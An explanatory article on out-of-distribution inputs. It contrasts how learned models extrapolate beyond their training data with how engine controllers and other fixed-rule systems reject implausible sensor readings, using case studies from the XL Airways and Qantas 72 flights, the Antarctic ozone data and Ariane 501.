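# Out-of-distribution inputs: how learned models extrapolate and how rule-based controllers reject implausible readings

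## What is an out-of-distribution input?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that would never or almost never appear in a model's training data. The term comes from machine learning, but the same problem arises in machines that don't use machine learning. For example, if an engine coolant sensor reads −60 °C, a wire may have broken, or the reading may be correct because the car stood overnight in eastern Siberia, where winter air has fallen that low.

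A broken wire reads as cold because the sensor contains a thermistor, a resistor whose resistance rises as the coolant cools. The engine's computer converts the resulting voltage into a temperature, so a break in the wire, which amounts to infinite resistance, registers as extreme cold. In its repair instructions for the 2010 Prius, Toyota (2022) lists −40 °C as the reading on the diagnostic display when the circuit is open; a computer with a longer scale would show a lower temperature. Real cold of −60 °C is also a problem, because it is below these sensors' usual measuring range, which is −40 to +130 °C according to Clemson University.

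### Written rules and learned functions

The engine's computer is a controller, a device that reads sensors many times a second and sets the machine's actuators, which here are the fuel injectors and the spark. Engineers write its rules in advance. Under one rule in Toyota's *Fail-Safe Conditions*, the computer discards any coolant temperature reading below −50 °C and uses a standard value instead, typically 80 °C.

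A learned model gets its behaviour from examples instead. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes such a model as a function with adjustable parameters, which training alters until the function approximates some relationship in the world. Each example pairs an input x with a desired output y. For a cold-start model, x might be the coolant temperature and y the injection time that gave a clean start. Training then looks for the function g with the smallest average loss, where the loss is a measure of how wrong a prediction is. With the squared loss that Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, use, the quantity to minimise over m examples is

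(1/m) Σ |g(xᵢ) − yᵢ|²

Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the coldest is at −20 °C. The training loss is a sum over these examples, so it has no term for −60 °C. Two functions that agree at −20 °C and above but differ widely at −60 °C have the same loss, so the data give no reason to prefer either. The trained model will still return an injection time for −60 °C, because its formula accepts any number. That output depends on the form of the function and the training procedure, and the data constrain it only through those two.

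Theorists treat the examples as random draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. For the cold-start model, this distribution reflects the cars, climates and seasons in which engineers collected their recordings.

### Support, density and convex hull

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) defines it exactly as the set of points for which every open region around the point, however small, has positive probability. If training temperatures are spread evenly between −20 and 110 °C, the support is that interval, and −60 °C lies outside it.

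Support indicates only whether an input is possible, while density measures how much probability lies near it. An input can therefore be within the support and still be unfamiliar because its density is very low. Suppose the training temperatures follow a bell curve centred on 90 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C. A bell curve never reaches zero, so its support is the whole number line, which includes −60 °C. But that reading is 30 standard deviations below the mean, where the density is about 10⁻¹⁹⁵ of its peak value.

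For this reason *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for methods that detect unfamiliar inputs, defines OOD samples as those with arbitrarily small density under the reference distribution. Using density in practice requires a threshold, though, and the choice is partly arbitrary. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) illustrates this problem with increasingly perturbed images. At a moderate level of perturbation, a classifier has already lost accuracy on the images, and it is unclear whether they should count as OOD. The "almost never" in the definition above also lacks an exact cutoff.

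The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For a single variable, this is the interval from the lowest example to the highest. For two variables, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

An input with two variables can be out of distribution even when each value is common on its own. For example, an engine running at one steady speed might draw 5 grams of air per second at 5% throttle, 70 at half throttle and 80 at full throttle (these figures are invented but plausible), with recordings scattered closely around that curve. A new pair of readings, 5 grams per second at full throttle, would be unlike any of the recordings. It would still pass a range check, which tests each value separately against two fixed limits. The air intake may be blocked, or the air flow meter may be wrong.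 The type of meter described in Toyota's *Engine Control Systems* infers airflow from the current that keeps a hot wire at constant temperature, and a coat of dirt on the wire would make the flow look smaller.

The convex hull excludes this pair, so it is a stricter test than two separate range checks, but it is still a loose one. The hull necessarily contains the average of the idle and full-throttle points, which is 52.5% throttle with 42.5 grams per second, although the engine draws about 70 grams per second at that throttle. *Everything all at once* (2025), which uses hulls to study pesticide mixtures, also cautions that regions inside the hull may have little or no support in the data.

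In some fields, the main problem is predicting the effects of combinations from data on single variables. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, consider training data in which only one variable is active at a time, as when a laboratory has tested each drug alone and wants to predict the effect of two together. If the full dose of each drug is 1, the training points lie on two lines, one along each axis, and every combination of the two drugs is outside the support. The hull is the triangle between the axes, so it contains a pair of 0.3 doses and excludes a pair of full doses, although the laboratory has tried neither.

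### False readings, new conditions and changed answers

People often use "distribution shift" for three situations that call for different responses.

A false reading comes from a fault in the measurement. For example, the coolant is at 85 °C, but a broken wire causes the controller to receive a reading of −60 °C. The correct amount of fuel is still what a warm engine needs.

In a true but unprecedented condition, the sensor correctly measures something new. The coolant really is at −60 °C, and the engine needs however much fuel will start it at that temperature, probably much more than usual. A faulty sensor can give the same reading, so no function of that number alone, whether engineers wrote it or training produced it, can give the right answer in both situations. Telling them apart takes further evidence, such as the outside air temperature or the coolant reading from a second ago.

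A change in the correct output is harder to notice, because the input looks ordinary. For example, the coolant may be at its usual 90 °C, but the driver has filled the tank with a high-ethanol blend, which needs a larger volume of fuel for the same air. The old injection time is now wrong, and a test that checks only the coolant temperature will not detect the problem. Machine-learning researchers call this concept shift, meaning that the relationship between input and correct output has changed, while the inputs may have stayed the same.

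Concept shift is well defined only where the training distribution determines the correct output. On a set of inputs with probability zero, a conditional probability can take any value, because no other quantity in probability theory depends on it. So if the training distribution never produces −60 °C, whether the correct output there has changed since training has no definite answer, even though physics determines the right amount of fuel for an engine at that temperature. Chen and Xia address this by matching each new input with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, so that the total distance between matched inputs is as small as possible, and then comparing the correct outputs across each match. The result can be estimated, but it measures something different from a change at a single point.

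### Reweighting familiar inputs, or leaving the support

The distribution of inputs can shift a lot without introducing any new kind of input. Suppose 90% of the engine starts in the training data were warm and 10% cold, and the manufacturer then sells the car in a northern country where 40% are warm and 60% cold. The model's injection times are off by 1% on warm starts and 5% on cold ones, so its average error rises from 1.4% to 3.4%, even though the model is the same and its training data included both kinds of start.

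This is covariate shift, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of outputs for any given input stays the same. The standard remedy, importance weighting, dates from a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. Each training example's loss is multiplied by the ratio of the input's new probability to its old one. Here a warm start gets a weight of 40/90, about 0.44, and a cold start gets 60/10, or 6. Training can then minimise the weighted average loss over the old data, which estimates the loss in the new market.

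The correction reduces precision. With 1,000 examples, the 100 cold starts now carry 60% of the weight, and by the usual formula for effective sample size, the whole set gives about as much precision as 265 equally weighted examples. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes standard importance weighting as unstable in finite samples for this sort of reason, and discusses a milder version that pulls the weights towards 1, which reduces noise but leaves some mismatch.

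None of this helps with −60 °C. The old probability of that input is zero, so the ratio has a zero in its denominator, and there is no example to weight. Collecting ten times as many starts from the same cars in the same climates would not help either. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that established methods for adapting a model to a new distribution typically require data from that distribution, or assume either that its support lies inside the training support or that the causal structure is known.

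Some guarantees don't assume overlapping supports, but most of them are weak. The usual theorem, as Adcock and colleagues describe it, bounds the error on the new distribution by the error on the old one plus a term for the distance between the two. More training data reduces the old error but not the distance. The distance also grows with the number of variables d. If each variable's range expands from [0, 1] to [0, 1 + δ], the distance is proportional to δ√d, so stretching the ranges of 100 variables by 10% each gives the same distance as doubling the range of one. Adcock and colleagues prove much stronger guarantees for a class of very smooth functions, even when all the new inputs lie outside the training support, so a large distance doesn't necessarily mean a large error.

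### Two meanings of extrapolation

Interpolation usually means estimating between known points, and extrapolation means estimating beyond them. The boundary between the two is usually obvious with one variable, but with many variables it depends on the definition, and researchers have used different ones.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as handling a new input inside the convex hull of the training set, and extrapolation as handling one outside it. The paper cites a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands in the hull of N earlier ones goes to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. This threshold is about 50 points for d = 20 and about 11 trillion for d = 100. Even a small image has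 several hundred dimensions, at least one for each pixel.

Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues passed images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet (both photographs) through a trained network and kept a random subset of the 512 features it computes. With ten features, at least 90% of the test images in each dataset lay inside the hull of the training images. With thirty, this fell to 14% for MNIST, about 1% for ImageNet and practically zero for CIFAR. They conclude that in more than about 100 dimensions a new input almost surely lies outside the hull, and that current models therefore extrapolate nearly all the time.

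Nearly all the test images in these collections lie outside the hull, yet they are of the same kind as the training images, and good networks classify most of them correctly. Balestriero and colleagues therefore conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how a model will perform.

A new point with many variables can easily fall outside the convex hull of the training data, even when it comes from the same distribution. Suppose 1,000 training points and one new point come from the same distribution, and each has many independent variables. On any single variable, the chance that the new value is the highest or lowest so far is 2 in 1,001. The chance of at least one such record is 18% with 100 variables and 86% with 1,000. One record is enough to put the point outside the hull, and there are many more ways to fall outside it, because a weighted sum of the variables can also set a record. The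 new point is still no more unusual than the training points. An ordinary test on fresh data from the same distribution estimates a model's average error on such points, and the estimate is equally valid whether they fall inside the hull or outside it.

Points on a circle are a starker example. If 1,000 training points are spaced evenly around a circle, their hull is a polygon with 1,000 sides. Any new point on the circle that doesn't coincide with a corner is outside the hull, but by at most five millionths of the radius.

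Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, instead define extrapolation as prediction on a domain larger than the support of the training distribution. They measure extrapolation error as the average loss over inputs outside the support. If the training distribution covers the circle, every new point on the circle is inside the support and requires no extrapolation. The half-throttle engine with too little air is the opposite case, because it is inside the hull but outside the support. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) adopt the support definition in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* and note that it is not completely compatible with the hull definition.

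A third position keeps the hull test but applies it in a different space. In reply to Balestriero and colleagues, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the last hidden layer of small image classifiers from 128 numbers per image to far fewer. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, each about its own space. That seems correct, but it also counts against the hull test, because whether an image lies inside the hull depends on the coordinates used to describe it. Whether the image belongs to the support stays the same under any continuous and reversible change of coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that, even in the compressed space, distance to the nearest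 training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did.

The support also has a drawback, because unlike the hull, it cannot be computed from the examples. A list of 10,000 starts whose coldest entry is −20 °C is equally consistent with a training distribution that stops there and one that reaches −25 °C once in a million starts.

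## What does a rule-based controller do with an out-of-range reading?

Engineers write the limits for sensor readings into an engine controller's program, so nobody has to estimate them from examples. When a reading crosses a limit, the controller usually waits to confirm that the problem lasts, then stores a fault code and replaces the reading with a substitute value. For some faults, it reduces power or stops the engine. It also compares readings inside the limits with those from other sensors, because a faulty sensor can still give readings within the limits.

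### Checking the voltage

What the controller receives from a coolant sensor is a voltage. In a common circuit, it feeds 5 volts through a fixed resistor to the thermistor, whose far end connects to ground, and measures the voltage between the two:

V = 5 × R / (R + 2.7)

Here R is the thermistor's resistance in kilohms, and 2.7 is a typical value for the fixed resistor. A typical thermistor has a resistance of 2.5 kΩ at 20 °C and 0.32 kΩ at 80 °C, which gives 2.4 V and 0.5 V. A short circuit to ground makes R zero, so the voltage drops to 0 V and the reading looks extremely hot. The voltage rises to 5 V if a wire breaks.

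The range check compares this voltage, or the temperature calculated from it, with two fixed limits. In Toyota's fail-safe table, the limits for both coolant and intake air are −50 °C and 138 °C. The lower limit corresponds to about 4.85 V in this circuit. Real coolant at −60 °C would give about 4.93 V, only 0.07 V less than a broken wire would give, and the controller rejects both readings.

A fault in the sensor's power supply can also distort its reading. In *Method for detecting malfunctioning in a sensor*, a patent application about air flow meters by Hartz, Strohmann and colleagues (2003), the controller therefore checks the supply voltage first. If the supply has failed, the controller skips the meter's range check and uses a substitute value.

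### Waiting before declaring a fault

A single bad reading may come from electrical noise or a loose connector on a rough road. In the method of Hartz and colleagues, an airflow reading below the minimum starts a timer, and the controller keeps using the measured value while the timer runs. If the fault lasts longer than a set time, the controller records the meter as faulty and activates the substitute. When a reading is too high, the controller may also hold the last valid value during the wait.

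Suppose the coolant temperature sensor's wire breaks while the coolant is at 88 °C. A controller that keeps using the measured value will inject as much fuel as an extremely cold engine needs until the timer runs out. One that holds the last valid value will act as if the coolant were still at 88 °C, which is nearly right because coolant takes minutes to warm or cool. An old airflow reading is much less useful, because airflow can change severalfold as soon as the driver presses the pedal.

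A controller may also wait before it resumes using a sensor. Hartz and colleagues require the meter's readings to stay within limits for a set time before the controller uses them again. In Toyota's table, the computer stops using the substitute coolant value when it no longer detects the fault, but after a knock sensor fault it keeps the protective setting until the driver switches off the ignition.

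A controller may also run the range check only in some operating states. The airflow in a running engine's intake pulses, so a working meter's output can reach its supply voltage. Hartz and colleagues therefore restrict the check to engine speeds and injection quantities at which an extreme reading would indicate a fault. In other states, the controller uses the reading unchecked. They argue that the reading is usually correct in those states, so using it produces lower emissions than switching to a substitute.

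### Plausibility checks

Suppose corrosion in the coolant sensor's connector adds 2 kΩ of resistance. With the engine at 80 °C, the circuit has a resistance of 2.32 kΩ instead of 0.32 kΩ, and the controller calculates a temperature of about 22 °C. That is a normal reading for an engine that has just started, so it passes the range check.

*Method of Verifying Component Functionality on EGR and Air Systems* (Keski-Hynnila, Hawkins and colleagues, 2009), a Detroit Diesel patent, describes a controller that checks components by comparing their readings with each other. The controller first checks that the engine has been in a suitable state for long enough. If the readings then disagree, a timer runs, and when it reaches a preset limit, the controller stores a fault and warns the driver.

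An airflow reading can be checked against a value calculated from the engine's size and speed and the air's pressure and temperature. A four-stroke engine draws in roughly its own volume of air every two revolutions, and the gas law gives the mass of that air. At 1 bar and 20 °C, 2 litres of air weigh about 2.4 grams, so a 2-litre engine at 2,000 revolutions per minute should draw roughly 40 grams per second. If the meter shows 20, either the meter is wrong or something is restricting the air. Hartz and colleagues run this kind of comparison with the exhaust-gas recirculation valve closed, since recirculated exhaust would take up some of the space in the cylinders.

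They also describe an earlier method that raises the limits on the airflow signal as the throttle opens. This could catch the example above of 5 grams per second at full throttle.

### What US rules require

Vehicle emission rules make many of these checks compulsory. The California Code of Regulations requires the on-board diagnostic system to detect circuit faults and out-of-range values in the sensors it covers and, where feasible, rationality faults. A rationality check verifies a signal's accuracy within its normal range by comparing it with all other available information. Where feasible, it must catch both high and low errors. Circuit and range monitoring normally runs continuously, with at least two samples per second. Rationality faults generally need their own fault codes, which helps a mechanic distinguish a broken wire from a drifting sensor.

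The coolant sensor has extra rules. Under one, the controller must report a fault if the reading takes too long to reach the temperature at which the controller can start using feedback from the exhaust to correct the fuel. The limit is two minutes if the engine starts within 8.3 °C of that temperature and five minutes if it starts 8.3 to 19.4 °C below it, although the regulator can allow longer. The corroded connector would probably fail this test because its reading would stay low while the engine warmed up. Another rule covers a sensor stuck at a reading within its range. For example, if another diagnostic runs only above 60 °C, the system must, as far as feasible, detect a coolant sensor that wrongly stays below 60 °C, since that sensor would keep the other diagnostic switched off.

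Under a US Environmental Protection Agency rule, EPA (2026), vehicles from model year 2027 must meet California's 2022 requirements, with some exceptions and delays. An older federal rule, EPA (2024), defines rationality checks as tests of whether inputs lie within ranges "based on other available operating parameters". It also requires the diagnostic output to distinguish actual signals from default values. Otherwise, a mechanic who saw the default 80 °C might conclude that the coolant sensor was working.

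The warning light also has a delay. Under the California Air Resources Board's draft *Title 13, California Code Regulations, Section 1968.2, Malfunction and Diagnostic System Requirements* (2005), the system stores a "pending" code within ten seconds of detecting a fault. If it detects the fault again by the end of the next drive on which the check runs, it stores a confirmed code and turns on the light. Otherwise, it erases the pending code. But if the engine enters a "limp home" mode that affects emissions or the diagnostics, the light generally has to come on within ten seconds.

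### Choosing a substitute, or stopping

Toyota's table, which covers two generations of the company's diagnostic systems, sets a response for each fault. These are some of them:

| Failed signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Coolant temperature | Use 80 °C |
| Intake air temperature | Use 20 °C |
| Air pressure (altitude) | Use 29.92 inches of mercury, the standard value at sea level |
| Airflow (newer system) | Fix the ignition timing at 5° and inject for 11.0 ms while starting, 3.5 ms at idle and 6.3 ms otherwise |
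| Knock sensor | Delay the spark by the maximum correction |
| One of two position sensors | Use the other sensor |
| Both position sensors | Engine will not restart |
| Ignition confirmation | Cut the fuel |

The temperature and pressure substitutes are typical values, and an engine can run tolerably on them when conditions are near normal. Without an airflow signal, the computer can't calculate the right amount of fuel, so it uses one of three injection times, depending on whether the engine is starting, idling or driving.

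If a knock sensor fails, Toyota's engine computer uses the most cautious spark timing instead of a typical value. Knock is uncontrolled combustion that can damage an engine, and delaying the spark suppresses it but reduces power somewhat. The computer responds more strictly to ignition faults, by cutting off the fuel. The igniter normally confirms each ignition command, and in the newer system the computer stops the fuel after two to six missing confirmations in a row. Without a spark, unburned fuel would flow into the exhaust and could overheat the catalyst.

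When the coolant wire breaks, the coolant is at 88 °C and the computer uses 80 °C instead, so the driver may notice only the warning light. The next morning the coolant is at −10 °C, but the computer still uses 80 °C and injects too little fuel for a cold start. The engine may start badly or not at all.

In one repair manual on Workshop Manuals, the substitute for an implausible coolant reading depends on the intake air temperature. When a short circuit to ground makes the coolant sensor read more than 140 °C, the controller assumes 101 °C if the intake air is warmer than 0.4 °C. If the air is colder than −5.4 °C, the controller uses the air temperature for the first three minutes after starting and then changes to 101 °C. The air temperature is a good estimate after a night outdoors, when the coolant and the air are at about the same temperature, but a poor one after a five-minute stop for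 fuel, when the air may be at −10 °C and the coolant still at 85 °C. In that case the engine will get too much fuel for three minutes, and the Toyota rule works better.

The controller described in the repair manual also generally stops updating its learned corrections for fuel, idle speed and knock, and uses the last valid ones. This keeps a false temperature reading from affecting corrections that the controller would still use after a repair.

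### Reserving part of the signal for faults

Many industrial sensors distinguish a broken wire from an extreme reading by sending their measurement as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA), where 4 mA represents the bottom of the measuring range. As Fend (2020) explains in *Baumer Guideline for Analog Sensor Interfaces*, a broken wire and a true zero both give no current on the older 0–20 mA scale, but a true zero gives 4 mA on the newer one, so no current means a fault.

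NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in process industries, standardised the fault levels in a recommendation called NE 43. Currents from 3.8 to 20.5 mA carry measurements, and those of 3.6 mA or less, or 21 mA or more, signal a failure. The narrow gaps between these bands are safety margins that sensors should not use. For a pressure sensor with a range of 0 to 400 millibars, the conversion is

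pressure = 400 × (current − 4) / 16

so the measurement band runs from −5 to 412.5 millibars. The extra 5 millibars at the bottom let the sensor measure a slight vacuum, which Fend notes can be important when pressure is used to measure the level of a liquid.

A sensor can also be set to send a failure current when, for example, it fails a self-test, corrodes or has too little power. Vaisala's *Default mA output value*, from the manual for an instrument that measures liquid concentration, says this makes it possible to tell an empty pipe from a failed instrument. NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021) announced a new edition that adds a safety margin for signal detection in control systems. The main fault levels appear unchanged, since a Texas Instruments datasheet (2023, revised September 2026) still gives them as below 3.6 mA and above 21 mA.

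The scheme cannot represent a true pressure far above the range. The formula gives 24 mA for 500 millibars, but that current signals a failure. A sensor that follows NE 43 must therefore either stop at 20.5 mA, which the controller reads as 412.5 millibars, or report a failure even though it is working.

### Voting among sensors

A controller can also recognise a false reading by comparing several measurements of the same quantity. If one of two coolant sensors reads 88 °C and the other 40 °C, at least one is wrong, but the controller needs other evidence to determine which. A third sensor usually provides that evidence.

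A common method is to use the median of three sensors. If they read 88, 90 and −60 °C, the median is 88 °C, whereas the average is 39 °C. As long as only one sensor is wrong, the median is either a correct reading or a wrong one that lies between two correct ones. The controller can also exclude a sensor that stays too far from the median for too long, and use the remaining two.

For an emergency shutdown, a plant may require two of three sensors to pass the danger limit. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of being falsely above it at a given moment, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are is

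3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 in 10,000. The calculation works the same way for sensors that fail to register a real danger. But it depends heavily on independence. If ice blocks two sensors in the same way, they will outvote the one that is correct, as has happened on aircraft.

### Past the edge of a look-up table

A reading that passes all these checks can still fall outside the data that engineers gave the controller. Controllers commonly store quantities such as injection time in look-up tables and interpolate between the entries. In an invented example, a table's coldest entries are 14 ms at −20 °C and 18 ms at −30 °C, so the controller injects for 16 ms at −25 °C. A reading of −45 °C passes the range check because it is above Toyota's −50 °C limit, but it is colder than any entry in the table.

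The result depends on what the engineer chose. With clipping, the controller treats −45 °C as −30 °C and injects for 18 ms. With linear extension, it continues the slope of the last two entries and gets 24 ms. It can also return an error and hand over to a fallback. In Simulink, a widely used program for designing controllers, the engineer makes this choice in the table's settings.

Clipping keeps the output within values that engineers entered, but doesn't account for any further change in what the engine needs. Linear extension continues the trend at the end of the table, which may not hold beyond it. Suppose injection time falls from 3 ms at 80 °C to 1.5 ms at 110 °C, where the table ends. At 138 °C, the hottest reading that passes Toyota's check, linear extension gives 0.1 ms, and the engine would probably stall. An engineer might reasonably extend the cold end of a table and clip the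 hot end.

A table with two inputs can also be unreliable when both readings are in range. A grid of throttle position against airflow has a cell for 5 grams per second at full throttle, even if no test engine ever ran that way. The number in that cell is then a guess, but the controller uses it as it would a measured value.

A range check tests whether a reading is physically possible, so it can accept a reading from conditions the controller wasn't designed for. Coolant can be at −45 °C, so that reading passes, although in this example nobody calibrated the fuel for it. According to DieselNet's *USA*, an overview of the US rules, manufacturers may disable diagnostic monitoring when an engine starts below 20 °F (about −7 °C) or runs above 8,000 feet. A car that starts at −45 °C may therefore be running outside its fuel table with some of its diagnostics switched off.

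## When do fixed checks give the wrong answer?

A fixed check fails when it accepts a false reading or rejects a true one. The response to a rejected reading can also do more damage than the reading would have done. Some of the best-documented cases involve two airliners, a satellite and a rocket, because investigators or the scientists involved published what the computers received and how they responded.

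### False readings accepted

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany left Perpignan, France, on flight 888T, a test flight before the aircraft went back to its owner. It had three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift.

Sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at 32,000 feet and stayed in the same positions until the end of the flight, according to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by the BEA, the French air accident investigators. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without protecting the sensors. BAAA, an online archive of air accidents, quotes the BEA's finding that water got inside the sensors and froze. James Albright notes in a case study of the accident that the two sensors froze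 at almost identical values.

When two of three sensors are blocked and freeze at a value that is normal for cruising flight, that value passes a range check, and the two blocked sensors outvote the third.

An aircraft that slows down in level flight needs a larger angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, to keep enough lift. The crew slowed the A320 to test its automatic protection against stalling, but the frozen sensors still showed the cruising angle, so the protection did not activate. The crew did not know about the blockage and were testing at a relatively low altitude, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA's final report. They lost control and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board. A plausibility check might have caught the fault, since the angle of attack should not stay constant while the speed falls and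 the nose rises.

Seven weeks earlier, false readings from a single unit had passed the checks on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. Three units on the aircraft processed sensor data and sent the results to the flight control computers. According to the official report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), *In-flight upset* (2011), Unit 1 began to send brief false values, called spikes, probably because it sometimes combined the value of one quantity with the label of another. For example, an altitude could arrive labelled as an angle of attack.

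The computers checked the three angles 25 times a second. Normally they used the average of angles 1 and 2. If either differed too much from the median of all three, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted longer than 1 second, they also rejected the unit for the rest of the flight. After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average of angles 1 and 2 without checking it against the third.

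Two spikes from unit 1 could therefore cause trouble if the second was present 1.2 seconds after the first began. Airbus simulated this sequence and reproduced the recorded movement of the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that pitch the aircraft up or down:

| Time from first spike | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 seconds | Spike, lasting less than 1 second | 2.3° | 2.3° (last good value) |
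| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | 26° (average) |

At 26°, the aircraft seemed to be close to a stall, so the computers pushed the nose down. For nearly two seconds, the captain's control stick had no effect. The movement threw most people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

The spikes were within the allowed range for an angle of attack, so a range check would have accepted them. A larger spike would have done less harm. By the same arithmetic, a spike of 58° would have raised the average above 30°, the threshold at which the computers switch to a mode without one of the two functions that pushed the nose down. The elevators would then have moved by at most 6° instead of 10°.

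For most other quantities, the computers used the median of the three units, which would have ignored both spikes. Airbus avoided the median for the angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the aircraft, while sensor 1 is on the left. If the aircraft slips sideways, both sensors on the right can be wrong in the same way. During a test flight in December 1991, an earlier version of the software had rejected a correct reading from sensor 1 for this reason. The redesign that followed included the 1.2-second rule. Airbus judged that the aircraft could safely use an old value for at most 1.2 seconds while manoeuvring, so the computers had to take a new one after that.

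According to the safety assessment for the redesign, false readings could push the nose down only if two units gave false angles at the same time. Airbus calculated the probability of this as less than one in a billion per flight hour. Like the earlier odds for voting sensors, a figure this small usually depends on the failures being independent, but a single wash can put water into two sensors on the same day. Two sensors did fail together on Flight 888T, although it was a different Airbus model and its false angles were too low instead of too high.

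### True readings rejected

In October 1983, a NASA satellite measured less ozone over Antarctica than its software treated as credible. According to a popular story, the software discarded these values, and NASA found the ozone hole in its old data only after British scientists announced it in May 1985. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace the story, and his *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990) includes a reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, who called the story a myth.

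Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, where 100 units equal a layer of pure ozone 1 millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure. McPeters wrote that the software flagged amounts below 180 units as possibly wrong but kept them in the data. The limit seemed reasonable because nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983. The instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and transmission errors and other faults were bound to spoil some of them.

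The software also couldn't calculate such low amounts reliably. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains that it relied on 21 standard profiles of the amount of ozone at each height, with totals from 200 to 650 units. Results far outside that range were unreliable. So the flags were partly right, because the exact numbers were doubtful even though the ozone really was very low.

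NASA's processing was running about nine months late, so the October 1983 data reached the team in mid-1984. The team noticed a sudden increase in flagged readings and checked the satellite against a ground station at the South Pole. The station had reported a normal-looking figure of about 300 units, which cast doubt on the satellite's reading of less than 180, a value that looked impossible but was correct. The station's operators had used the wrong wavelengths, and its figures were later withdrawn.

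New data from the South Pole agreed with the satellite readings in October 1984. The team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference that December, five months before the British paper appeared. McPeters traced the popular story to a NASA colleague who had not worked directly on the ozone data and gave a wrong answer in a television interview.

Joseph Farman, the British paper's lead author, was more critical of NASA's work. In an interview quoted in a reader comment on RealClimate, a climate science website, he said that about 70% of the October data had been flagged and nobody was looking at them. He agreed that NASA hadn't deleted the data. The conference summary supports McPeters on the main point, because it shows that his team was studying the low values before the British paper came out. But the flags did keep many true readings out of the normal results at first.

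As a temporary solution, the team extended the profiles in a straight line, much as a controller can extend the end of a look-up table. For 150 units, this means taking the 200-unit profile and subtracting the difference between the 250-unit and 200-unit profiles. Later balloon measurements showed that the extended profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the resulting maps of total ozone still had fairly small errors.

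### Harmful responses

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, took off on 4 June 1996. It broke up and exploded at about 3,700 metres, some 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, according to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The rocket had two identical inertial reference units, one in use and one as a backup, which measured its orientation and movement. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, says that the rocket behaved normally for the first 36 seconds, until both units failed.

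The failure began in a function that aligns the units before launch. On Ariane 4, this function had to keep running for a while after lift-off. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but engineers kept the old timing, so the function was still running about 30 seconds into the flight. One of its results, the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the result was much larger than the engineers had expected.

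The software then tried to convert this result from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. The number was too big, so the conversion caused an error. According to BTW Media, the specified response to such an error was to shut down the unit's processor. The two units shut down about one data cycle apart, because they ran the same software on nearly the same measurements. The rocket's main computer then processed a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and turned the engine nozzles sharply. The rocket swung off course, and the force of the air broke it apart.

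The horizontal bias was correct but too large for the space reserved for it. Its exact size no longer mattered, because the alignment function had no use after lift-off. If the software had clipped it to 32,767, the rocket would probably have flown on. Shutting down a unit makes sense after a random hardware fault, since the other unit can take over, but here the backup had the same problem.

Programmers had protected similar conversions in the same part of the software against this error. They left this one unprotected because they reasoned that the value would stay within limits, which was true on Ariane 4. Nobody tested that assumption on Ariane 5's trajectory. BTW Media reports that the units' specification omitted this trajectory, and that tests of the whole control system used simulated outputs instead of the real units. The inquiry concluded that the programme's reviews and tests had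 not included adequate analysis of the units, as quoted in This Day in Aviation's *4 June 1996, 12:34:38 UTC, T + 00:00:39*.

### Missed faults and false alarms

It might seem that stricter limits would prevent accidents such as those on the two Airbus flights. But a stricter limit also rejects more true readings. Suppose a car's controller compares the coolant temperature with the air temperature after a night outdoors, when the two should be about equal. It reports a fault if they differ by more than a threshold. In cars with working sensors, the difference follows a bell curve around 0 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C. A faulty coolant sensor reads 12 °C too high on average, with the same spread. If 100 cars out of 100,000 have a faulty sensor, one start of each car gives these results:

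| Threshold | False alarms | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 6 | 50 |
| 9 °C | 270 | 16 |
| 6 °C | 4,545 | 2 |

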